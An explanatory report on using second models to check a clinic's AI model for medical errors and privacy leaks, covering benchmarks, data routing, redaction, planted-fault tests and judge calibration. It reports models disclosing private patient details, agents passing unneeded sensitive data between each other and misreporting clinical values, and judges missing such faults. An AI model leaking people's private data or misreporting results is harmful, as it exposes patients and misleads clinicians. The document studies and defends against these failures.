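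Training a model for privacy doesn't guarantee that it will avoid leaks either. When it served as the single assistant, PrivacyAlign, a small model trained on people's judgments about privacy, disclosed 76.2% of the facts it should have withheld, three times as many as Sol.

### Why relevant-looking details leak most

Models rarely disclose private facts unrelated to the task. As the single assistant, Sol disclosed 0.2% of them. It disclosed 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact that the task required, and 42.9% of the facts that seemed relevant but should not have been used in the decision.

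A private detail attached to a relevant fact is hard to remove because both may be in the same sentence. In one PiSAs example, an employee can't meet between 10 and 11 because of a medical appointment. Whoever plans the meeting needs the time but not the reason, and a model that copies the sentence passes on both. To prevent the leak, the model has to write a new sentence that gives only the time.

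The woman's record might contain a line like "Avoid evening classes, as her new antidepressant makes her drowsy." The trainer should hear about the evening classes but not the antidepressant. A checker that tests only whether the sentence is relevant would approve it. It should check each detail separately, as PrivacyChecker does when it divides information into flows.

Instructions to be thorough make privacy leaks more likely. In an AgentCIScope task, a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to update a hiring manager about job candidates and to use the source's wording for anything that affects a candidate's standing. Because GPT-6 Astra copied the source carefully, it included a background check note about a candidate's criminal record, which nobody had asked for.

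PiSAs also tested a remedy on one kind of task, giving the system a version of each needed fact without the private detail and a warning about what was private. Disclosures fell substantially. As the researchers point out, someone must already have decided which details are private, a judgment that is difficult for the models. A clinic can make some of these decisions when it writes the record. If doctors enter exercise limits in one field and the reasons in another, the assistant can draft the trainer's note from the first field alone.

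### Do privacy judges agree with people?

A clinic also needs to know whether it can trust a model's verdict that a note contains a leak. Guo and colleagues tested this by using GPT-5.4 to check records of an agent's actions for leaks in 50 of the AgentCIScope tasks. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 92.0% of tasks (κ = 0.83) and on 95.5% of 157 individual items (κ = 0.887). With only 50 tasks, the true agreement rate for whole tasks could plausibly be from 81% to 97%.

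The researchers credit much of this accuracy to written rules. Every task has a *contract*, which lists each protected item, the person it concerns, its exact content, and who must not receive it. The judge has to name the item that leaked, where it went and at which step. This is close to ordinary fact-checking, because the judge only has to check whether a particular detail reached a particular person, not decide what privacy requires.

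Without such rules, judges can disagree about what counts as a leak. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied answers to prompts designed to extract personal information. Some judges counted only explicit disclosures, while others also counted advice on how to find the information. The best single judge agreed with human labels at a κ of 0.599, but a majority vote of five judges reached only 0.336. A judge that could use tools, such as programs that decode hidden text, reached 0.708. The tasks and models differ from those in AgentCIScope, so written rules explain only part of the gap between the two studies, but a panel of judges can't make up for an unclear definition of a leak.

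A judge can also correctly apply a questionable rule. In AgentCIScope, models wrote the contracts, and a human reviewer agreed with 94.3% of the items the models listed as protected. One doubtful case was whether a scholarship committee should see an applicant's detailed academic record.

People accepted fewer of the rules in PiSAs. Three annotators judged whether each of 600 facts was appropriate to use for the task, and their majority view matched the benchmark's label 86.5% of the time. In 80 of the 81 disagreements, the majority allowed a fact that the benchmark prohibited. PiSAs therefore penalizes models for some disclosures that most annotators would accept, and a checker with equally strict rules would raise false alarms.

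The clinic can write a contract for each kind of recipient, since it can't write one for every note. The contract for gym trainers might allow the clinic to share which exercises to avoid, safer alternatives and how long the limits last. It might exclude diagnoses, medicines and mental health information unless the patient has asked the clinic to share them. Broader advice seems to help less. When Wang and colleagues added a full page of general privacy guidelines to PrivacyChecker, GPT-4o's leak rate fell only from 8.3% to 7.3%, and the rate for Qwen3-14B without reasoning didn't fall.

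Even a specific rule leaves some cases open. If the trainer also plans the woman's diet, her kidney disease may be relevant after all, and the clinic should ask her before it sends the note.

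## Does checking itself spread private data?

A checker has to read the woman's psychiatric history to notice that the note to the trainer includes it, and it has to know about her kidney disease to reject the ibuprofen. She gave this information to her clinic. If the checker runs at another company, that company receives it too, and a panel of models from five such companies adds five recipients.

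Under contextual integrity, sharing data with a new recipient isn't automatically wrong. Patients expect a clinic to send blood samples to an outside laboratory, but the laboratory gets only a sample and a test request. The clinic could similarly limit what it sends to a checker if it knew how much of the patient's record each check needs.

### What models pass to each other

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much private data models exchange when they work together. They wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, half of which included an attack meant to extract data. A typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields, and the task needs about three of them. They tested each task with a single agent and with a coordinator and worker pair. Tests on five models from 2024 produced 4,979 usable runs.

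| Where private data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory the two agents shared | 46.7% |
| Any of these, two agents | 68.9% |

The pair's final outputs leaked private data less often than the single agent's. The researchers warn that this may be because the coordinator got a more structured prompt, so the comparison doesn't prove that a second agent makes outputs safer. The messages between the agents leaked private data far more often than either set of final outputs.

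The paper also states that an audit of final outputs alone would miss 41.7% of violations. But that figure, 68.9% minus 27.2%, is a share of all 4,979 runs, including those with no leak. About 3,430 runs leaked somewhere, and an output audit would have missed 2,076 of them, or about 60%. In healthcare, it would have missed about 72%.

These rates don't predict what would happen at the clinic, because they depend on the model and the test setup. Messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large, and newer models may behave differently. In a smaller test of four software frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. Messages in the main test leaked in 69.3% of runs even without an attack, which contradicts El Yagoubi and colleagues' explanation that the attacks caused the gap between the two tests.

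### Is it a leak if no outsider sees it?

AgentLeak counts any field in a message that the task doesn't need as a leak, even if both agents belong to the same system. Two experts rated how necessary each field was for the task. For example, it is a leak to send a patient's full medical history to a scheduling agent that needs only a name and some preferred times. PiSAs similarly counts private facts that reach the assistants' shared notes.

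One objection is that if one organisation runs both agents and secures their logs, the patient may be no worse off when the scheduling agent reads too much. El Yagoubi and colleagues largely accept this. They distinguish between breaking a rule about unnecessary sharing, raising the risk of a later breach, and an actual breach, and say that their benchmark mainly measures the first. But they argue that unnecessary copies give an attacker more places to look and may end up in a log that someone else reads.

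The objection is much weaker when the checker runs at another company, because the message then leaves the clinic's control. AgentLeak didn't test this case, since both agents in a run used the same model. Some of what the benchmark counts as a leak would also be legitimate in a medical check, because an agent that checks prescriptions needs to see the diagnosis, unlike a scheduling agent.

### Where Microsoft's second model gets its data

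Microsoft's Critique, in which Claude reviews GPT's drafts, works only after an administrator has allowed Anthropic's models. Microsoft lists Anthropic as a *subprocessor*, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf, and Microsoft's data protection terms apply. Microsoft says subprocessors may use the data only to provide the service it hired them to provide.

The contract limits what Anthropic may do with the data but doesn't by itself determine where the data goes. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reported in June that data travelled from Microsoft's cloud to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States. Claude was also outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data in Europe, so European organisations had to switch Claude on themselves.

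*Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) announced in November that Claude's processing in Copilot would move inside the boundary by the end of 2026. *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (Topedia Blog, 2026) adds that Microsoft will turn Claude on from 9 December for organisations in the region that have never chosen a setting. *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same date for Britain. An organisation that does nothing will then have given the permission that Critique requires, although a user still has to select Critique.

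Some of Anthropic's most advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5, can be used only if Anthropic keeps the data sent to them. Microsoft warns that Anthropic then controls how the data is stored and may process it outside the customer's region. These models are off unless an administrator allows them. So a clinic that wants the strongest checker may have to accept less control over its patients' data.

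Buying the same model through a different service can also change the terms. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that on Microsoft Foundry, which developers use to build their own applications, automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's staff even when Claude runs on Microsoft's cloud.

### What data minimisation requires

In the EU, the data minimisation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. A clinic therefore can't send the woman's whole file to check a painkiller. But the data must also be adequate, so the clinic can't leave out her diagnosis if the drug check depends on it.

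The clinic remains responsible for data that a supplier processes on its behalf. The supplier needs the clinic's authorisation, which can be general, before it brings in another company. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that sharing data unnecessarily between agents could break the minimisation rule even if no outsider sees it. They add that regulators have not yet settled how the law treats messages between agents.

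### Removing details before the check

A filter on the final output comes too late, because the checker has already read the record. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested several defences on tasks without attacks, including these:

| Defence | Leaks in the final output | Leaks between agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Prompt asking for privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Filter on the final output | 1% | 31% |

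The clinic has to remove the details before the checker sees them. It could send any of these versions of the woman's case:

| What the checker reads | Can it catch the ibuprofen error? |
|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, kidney disease, psychiatric history, sore knee, plan with ibuprofen | Yes |
| Woman in her forties, kidney disease, sore knee, plan with ibuprofen | Yes |
| Woman in her forties, sore knee, plan with ibuprofen | No |

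A checker that reads the last version can approve the plan without making a mistake, but the clinician then sees a dangerous plan that has passed a check, which may be worse than an unchecked one. The second version protects the patient's privacy far better than the first and keeps everything the drug check needs.

A redaction tool could easily produce the last version instead of the second. AgentLeak's severity scale gives a diagnosis the same top weight as a social security number. That makes sense for a message to a stranger, but a tool that removed the most sensitive fields first would delete the kidney disease diagnosis. The tool should at least leave a marker where it removes a diagnosis, so that the checker can report that it lacks information and escalate the case.

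Simple redaction tools also miss a lot of private data. In the researchers' test of leak detectors, matching fixed patterns found only 18% of leaks, because models usually paraphrase. A model might write that a patient is being treated for diabetes without giving the diagnostic code. Adding a language model raised the share to 93%. Redacting free text well therefore probably requires a language model too, and if another company runs that model, that company also receives the private data.

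El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested redaction, using an interceptor that masks every field a task doesn't need in messages and shared memory. In 120 scenarios, it cut leaks between agents from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The interceptor had a list of the fields each task needed, and a clinic would have to write its own list. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, agents completed only 35% to 65% of tasks under settings that blocked all sharing of sensitive data.

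These figures measure completed tasks, not faults that a checker missed. An agent can often book an appointment without knowing the diagnosis, but a checker needs the diagnosis to judge the ibuprofen, so careless redaction could reduce a medical checker's performance by much more than five points.

Removing the name doesn't make the woman anonymous either. Her age, a rare disease and the name of a small town could be enough to identify her. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy in LLM-based Recommendation*, also warn that models can infer personal traits from a user's history even when the history doesn't state them. Under the GDPR, the second version is still personal data when the clinic holds it, because the clinic can link it back to her.

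### Running the checker locally

If the checker runs on the clinic's own computers, it can read the whole record without sending anything to another company. The clinic still has to control who can read the checker's inputs and logs, and it can use only models that it can download and run on its own hardware.

For finding privacy leaks, small models may be good enough. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared two open models with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 240 labelled pieces of text:

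| Judge | Leaks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.9% | 4.1% |

The open models did almost as well as GPT-4o mini, but that was a cheap model, so the test doesn't show how much worse they are than the best models. The task was also narrow, since the judge only had to recognise private information in a short text.

Medical advice requires more knowledge, so a local checker may lose more accuracy there. In the ophthalmology study, the open-source council's plans were potentially harmful more than twice as often as the flagship council's. Song's weaker outside checkers did no better than self-review.

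The clinic could therefore use a different model for each check. The privacy check on the trainer's note involves the most sensitive details but requires little medical knowledge, so a local model could compare the note with the clinic's rules for trainers. The drug check needs a strong model but not the woman's name or psychiatric history, so the clinic could send it to an outside provider in the shortened form. Nobody seems to have measured how many faults this arrangement would miss.

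### Sending only claims, or splitting the record

The clinic can shorten the outside request further by sending a single claim, such as "Ibuprofen is suitable for an adult with chronic kidney disease." This gives the checker enough information to find the error but reveals very little about the woman. But if the generator writes the claim, it may leave out her kidney disease again. It is safer to have a program attach the same kinds of facts from the record to every drug claim, including diagnoses, current medicines, allergies and an age range.

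A checking model that sees only the claims will also miss omissions such as the missing referral. The clinic would need to look for those locally or send a fuller description of the case without the patient's identity.

Splitting the record among several checkers means that no single one receives the whole record, but a checker can't find a conflict between two facts if it has only one of them. If one checker gets the list of medicines and another gets the list of diagnoses, neither can flag the ibuprofen. In PiSAs, separate assistants also gathered fewer of the facts they needed.

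The clinic should therefore split the record by type of check, keeping together the facts that affect the same decision. The drug checker would get the medicines and diagnoses, and the privacy checker would get the note and its recipient. If both checkers run at the same provider, that provider may still be able to recombine the parts.

### Deleting the logs

Logs can contain more private data than the messages a model sends. In a sample of 100 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues found private data in 74% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's requests to outside tools and in 85% of its logs. A log can record a private detail from the model's reasoning even when the model doesn't send it.

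Deleting logs can prevent the clinic from learning why the checker missed something, though it doesn't affect the check itself. If the woman's kidneys get worse after she takes ibuprofen, the clinic will want to know whether the checker had her diagnosis. The clinic could compromise by deleting the full text soon after the check and keeping a short entry with the claim, the verdict, the model's version and which fields the checker received. The entry would show whether the checker received the diagnosis without recording the diagnosis itself.

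The clinic can delete only its own copies. Topedia Blog's *New Microsoft 365 Admin setting to control AI Models in Preview* quotes Anthropic as saying that it keeps prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5, for 30 days on every platform. If the clinic sends the woman's record to one of these models and deletes its own log that evening, Anthropic will still have a copy for the rest of the 30 days.

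## How should a checking scheme be tested and run?

Before adding a second model, the clinic can estimate how the checks would affect its doctors. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them faulty, and the checker catches 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendation | 30 | 20 | 50 |
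| Sound recommendation | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision is 30 out of 125, or 24%, so clinicians read about four flags for each real fault. Of the 875 recommendations the checker passes, 20 are faulty. That is 2.3%, compared with 5% without a check, so the risk of a fault in a passed recommendation is still almost half what it was.

If only 10 of the 1,000 are faulty, clinicians read more than 17 flags for each fault the same checker catches.

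### How much does a missed fault cost?

A stricter checker misses fewer faults but takes up more of the doctors' time. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six open models as judges of AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated medical records system. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B caught 96% of the planted errors and flagged 14% of the correct work. The smaller gpt-oss-20B caught 71% and flagged 1%.

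At those rates, with 50 faulty recommendations in 1,000, the larger model would catch about 12 more faults than the smaller one and raise about 136 more flags, or 11 flags for each additional fault. With 10 faulty recommendations, it would raise more than 50 flags for each additional fault. A doctor who needs five minutes per flag would spend about an hour for each additional fault in the first case and over four hours in the second.

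An hour is worth spending to prevent kidney damage, but it is a long time to spend adding a missing tip about ice packs. The clinic can therefore use a strict checker for drugs and a more lenient one for minor advice.

### Planting faults

Ghafouri's study shows how to run a test with planted faults. It starts with 193 runs that had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based program. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Each judge then assessed the originals and the copies separately. If $b_{10}$ is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty copy, $b_{01}$ the number in which it flags only the original, and $n$ the number of pairs, the score is

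$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}.$$

This score shows when a checker flags plans indiscriminately. Judges that saw only the task and the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. On errors that left the answer unchanged, their average score was −0.01, so their flags gave no information about whether a run contained such an error.

The clinic could likewise plant faults in copies of plans its doctors have approved. It would replace paracetamol with ibuprofen in one copy, delete a referral from another and add a psychiatric history to a note. A doctor should confirm each planted fault, because some faults planted by a model turn out not to be errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests reviewers of scientific papers, a manual audit found that 82.5% of the planted errors were valid.

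Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in conference papers and caution that unnatural wording could reveal some of them. People who read 50 of the contradictions found that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* warns that models may plant the kinds of mistakes other models easily notice.

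A planted fault can look natural without being typical of real faults. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 83.7% of the faulty programs written by models for students' work, and rated the models' errors as more plausible than real ones. But the models mostly produced tidy mistakes with a single cause, while the students' mistakes were messier. The clinic should therefore base its planted faults on past incidents and corrections by its own doctors.

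The number of faults in each case matters too. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) had models audit records of trading decisions. One, deepseek-v4-pro, reported a particular planted violation in 93% of cases, but in only 30% when the case contained a second valid finding. The prompts said there was exactly one tampered record, so the model may have stopped after finding one. The knee plan has several faults, so the clinic should test plans with none, one and several, and shouldn't tell the checker how many to expect.

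Planted faults are a poor way to measure precision. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted false claims in source passages, had three models write answers from them, and had the same models judge the answers against the original passages. People then reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found none that was clearly a false alarm. In most cases the judge had found a real error that nobody had planted.

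### Reading plans the checker has passed

To measure recall on natural faults, doctors have to read some of the plans that the checker passed. If they read only the flagged plans, they learn the checker's precision but nothing about the 20 faults it missed. The clinic should draw the sample at random, mix passed plans with flagged ones, and hide the checker's verdicts until the doctors have recorded their own.

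The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose doctors read 200 of the 875 passed plans and find 5 faulty ones, or 2.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 5.7%, which means about 7 to 50 missed faults among all 875 plans. Since the checker caught 30 faults, its recall could be from 37% to 81%. If 20 of the 875 plans were faulty, a sample of 100 would include none of them about 9% of the time.

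Between samples, the clinic can run the label-free test from Gorbett and colleagues as a warning system, although it misses errors that both models make consistently.

### Testing each pair separately

A checker's error rates depend on which model it checks. In Selvam and Ghosh's study, GPT-5.4's precision was 94.0% on its own answers and 77.9% on Grok 4.3's. Grok refused to answer far more often, and judges often flagged refusals, so part of the gap comes from Grok's behaviour and how the researchers labelled answers.

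*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can badly distort a comparison between them. Fiedler measures a judge by Youden's J, which for a checker is recall minus the false-alarm rate. A useless checker scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and the checker in the clinic's example scores 0.5. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when judging answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it appeared 33 points less accurate when Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates.

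The correction itself is simple. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a 1978 formula for imperfect medical tests, which for the clinic becomes

$$\text{fault rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

In the example, this gives $(0.125 - 0.10)/(0.60 - 0.10)$, or 5%, which is the true rate. Suppose the clinic then installs a new generator and the flag rate rises to 15%. With the old error rates, the formula gives a fault rate of 10%, double the earlier rate. But if the new model's style makes the checker raise false alarms on 12.5% of sound plans, the true fault rate is only 5.3%. The clinic can tell which is the case only by having doctors label some of the new model's plans.

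### Correcting the checker's count with a few labels

Suppose doctors label 400 random recommendations, and the checker alone reviews another 10,000 and flags 1,250 of them. The labelled sample looks like this:

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors find a fault | 11 | 7 |
| Doctors find no fault | 37 | 345 |

The doctors' fault rate is 18 out of 400, or 4.5%, with a margin of error of 2.0 points. A method called prediction-powered inference also uses the 10,000 unlabelled verdicts. Let $\tilde{s}$ be 1 when the checker flags a plan and $s$ be 1 when the doctors find a fault. With $N$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled plans, the estimate is

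$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j).$$

The first term is the flag rate on the unlabelled plans, 12.5%. Adding the second term, the difference the doctors found (4.5% minus 12.0%), corrects this rate to 5.0%.

The corrected estimate has a margin of error of 3.2 points, which is wider than the margin from the labels alone. The checker was wrong on 44 of the 400 labelled plans, so the correction adds more uncertainty than the extra verdicts remove. The usual remedy is a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the labels-only estimate. Here the best weight on the corrected estimate is about 0.2, which gives 4.6% with a margin of 1.9 points. The 10,000 extra verdicts improve the estimate about as much as 46 more labels would.

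Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method using the same data can do much better. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, even an unlimited number of verdicts can't stretch the labels by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

In the clinic's sample, $\rho^2$ is about 0.11, so 400 labels can do the work of at most about 450.

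They also prove a more general limit: if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so the judge's verdicts can at most halve the number of labels needed. This limit applies to the clinic's checker, because 885 of its 1,000 verdicts are correct while 950 of the assistant's recommendations are sound. Agreement with doctors is a misleading measure here because a checker that never flagged anything would agree with them 95% of the time.

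The limit no longer holds if checking is much easier than the original task. A checker that makes half as many mistakes as the generator could make the labels as useful as up to four times as many. In Dorner and colleagues' main experiments, the number of labels needed fell by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7B. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* reports that adding known bounds on the judge's errors gives more accurate estimates than prediction-powered inference, but the clinic would first have to know those bounds.

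The limit applies only to estimating how often the assistant is wrong. The checker still catches 30 of the 50 faults, which may be reason enough to use it.

The two corrections need different samples. Prediction-powered inference requires a random sample of the plans the clinic wants to assess. Lee and colleagues' formula also works with a sample that contains extra faulty plans, which helps when faults are rare. However, the checker's error rates must be the same in that sample as in the plans being assessed. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled cases were needed for a confidence interval narrower than 10 points.

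### When to escalate

A clinician should review any plan with missing diagnoses or an undecided drug check. Other escalation rules depend on the checker's confidence. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), Jung, Brahman and Choi had models choose the better of two answers. They started with a cheap model and moved to a stronger one if its confidence fell below a threshold. If the strongest model wasn't confident enough either, the system gave no verdict.

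The researchers set each threshold using questions that people had already judged. They started with the highest threshold and lowered it for as long as a cautious estimate of the disagreement rate stayed within the user's limit. Suppose the clinic will accept 10% disagreement and a 10% chance that the calibration is wrong. If 100 labelled cases lie above the threshold, up to 5 disagreements are acceptable, but 6 are too many. For a limit $\alpha$ and an error chance $\delta$, the guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

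$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \text{threshold}) \geq 1-\alpha.$$

On questions from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the escalation scheme met it in 91% of 1,000 random trials. The scheme gave a verdict on only 63% of the questions, and GPT-4 gave 17.5% of those verdicts.

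The scheme estimated each model's confidence by showing it sample judgments by several simulated people and averaging its answers, because the models' own probabilities were too high. With one simulated person, the scheme cost about a third less than asking GPT-4 every question once, but with five it cost almost three times as much. These costs don't include paying people to decide the remaining 37%.

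The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the kind of cases the scheme will judge. It held when the researchers calibrated on some chatbots and tested on others, but it may not hold after every model update. The guarantee also assumes that disagreement becomes less common as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out that this may not be true in practice, and train a separate model to estimate confidence. *SCOPE* is another method that lets users choose an acceptable error rate.

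A larger problem for the clinic is that the guarantee only measures how often the checker agrees with doctors. Since 95% of the clinic's plans are sound, a checker that confidently passed every plan would meet a 90% agreement target and miss every fault. The clinic should instead limit the share of passed plans that are faulty. To show with 90% confidence that this share is below 1%, doctors would have to read about 230 random passed plans and find no faults. Doctors can also miss faults, so a checker that agrees with them may still be wrong.

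### An order of checks for the clinic

| Order | Fault | Test | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing data or an impossible dose | A program checks the record and compares doses with fixed limits | Clinician |
| 2 | Ibuprofen with kidney disease | A strong checker compares each drug with the diagnoses and the drug label | Clinician |
| 3 | Missing referral | A checker lists the expected actions before it reads the plan | Clinician, item by item |
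| 4 | Psychiatric history in the trainer's note | A local checker compares the final note with the rules for trainers | Clinician, or the patient if the rules leave it open |
| 5 | Unequal referrals | A counterfactual test on about 400 stored requests | The doctors who set the acceptable gap |

The first four checks run on every recommendation or note they apply to, and the last runs every few months. The outside drug checker receives a redacted record. The privacy check comes after the medical checks because a correction can add private details. If a clinician edits the note afterwards, the privacy check runs again.

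The program comes first because it costs little to run and makes different mistakes from a language model. In Ghafouri's study, the rule-based program caught every wrong dose and every skipped laboratory test, but none of the 60 wrong codes for a test, drug or referral. The language models caught 95% of those. A majority of the six judges found 87% of all the planted errors, and adding the program raised this to 97%. This comparison makes the program look somewhat better than it is, because correct runs were included only if they passed the program, so it couldn't raise any false alarms on them.

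The clinic should log passes as well as flags, and each short log entry should also include the checker's reason and the clinician's decision. The reasons are worth keeping because a checker can identify an error and still approve the plan. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for approving runs in which the agent had misreported a clinical value, and nine of them mentioned that the value contradicted the record.

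The treating clinician decides on each plan, but someone else at the clinic should be responsible for the scheme as a whole. That person sets the thresholds before the test, reads the monthly figures and can switch the assistant off.

### When to test again

The clinic needs to test the scheme again when it changes a model, a prompt or the source of its drug labels. Testing a new checker takes fairly little work because it can review the plans that doctors have already labelled. But a new generator writes different plans, so doctors have to label a new sample.

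Before switching to a new model version, the clinic can give the old and new versions the same stored requests and run the planted faults again. A few changed verdicts don't prove that anything is wrong, since the same judge in Ghafouri's study gave the same verdict twice in only 93.4% of cases. Until the doctors have labelled enough of a new generator's plans, they should review more of the ones that the checker passes. The clinic should also repeat the planted-fault test on a schedule, in case a provider changes a model without notice.

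### A second checker, a stronger one or better evidence?

Suppose the clinic adds a second checker that is as good as the first and sends a plan to a doctor if either one flags it. If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.3, and so do their false alarms, the pair catches 38 of the 50 faults but raises 155 false alarms. The last row of the table shows a single checker that is stronger or has better evidence, which raises its recall to 80% and lowers its false-alarm rate to 4%. Each flag takes a doctor five minutes to review.

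| Arrangement | Faults caught | False alarms | Doctors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 30 | 95 | 10 hours |
| Two checkers, either can flag | 38 | 155 | 16 hours |
| One improved checker | 40 | 38 | 6.5 hours |

The second checker is still worth having if catching one more fault matters more than saving about eight reviews, or 40 minutes of a doctor's time. If both checkers must object before a doctor sees the plan, false alarms fall to 35, but the pair catches only 22 faults.

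The improved checker's rates are invented, but Ghafouri's results suggest that the best first step is to give the checker the data that the records system returned to the agent. When judges saw the agent's actions but not this data, they flagged 39% of correct runs. With the data, they flagged 7%, and their average score rose by 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall improvement and made misreported values harder to detect.

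Choosing a stronger model helped less than giving the checker the record and the drug label. Moving from Qwen3 8B to Qwen3 32B raised the score from 0.67 to 0.81 and cut false alarms from 13% to 5%. A medical model was not always better. MedGemma 27B did worse than the general model Gemma 3 27B and missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. Combining all six judges raised the score only to about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge. The clinic should therefore give its checker the record and the drug label first, then try a stronger model, and pay for a second model only if it catches enough additional faults in the clinic's own labelled sample.
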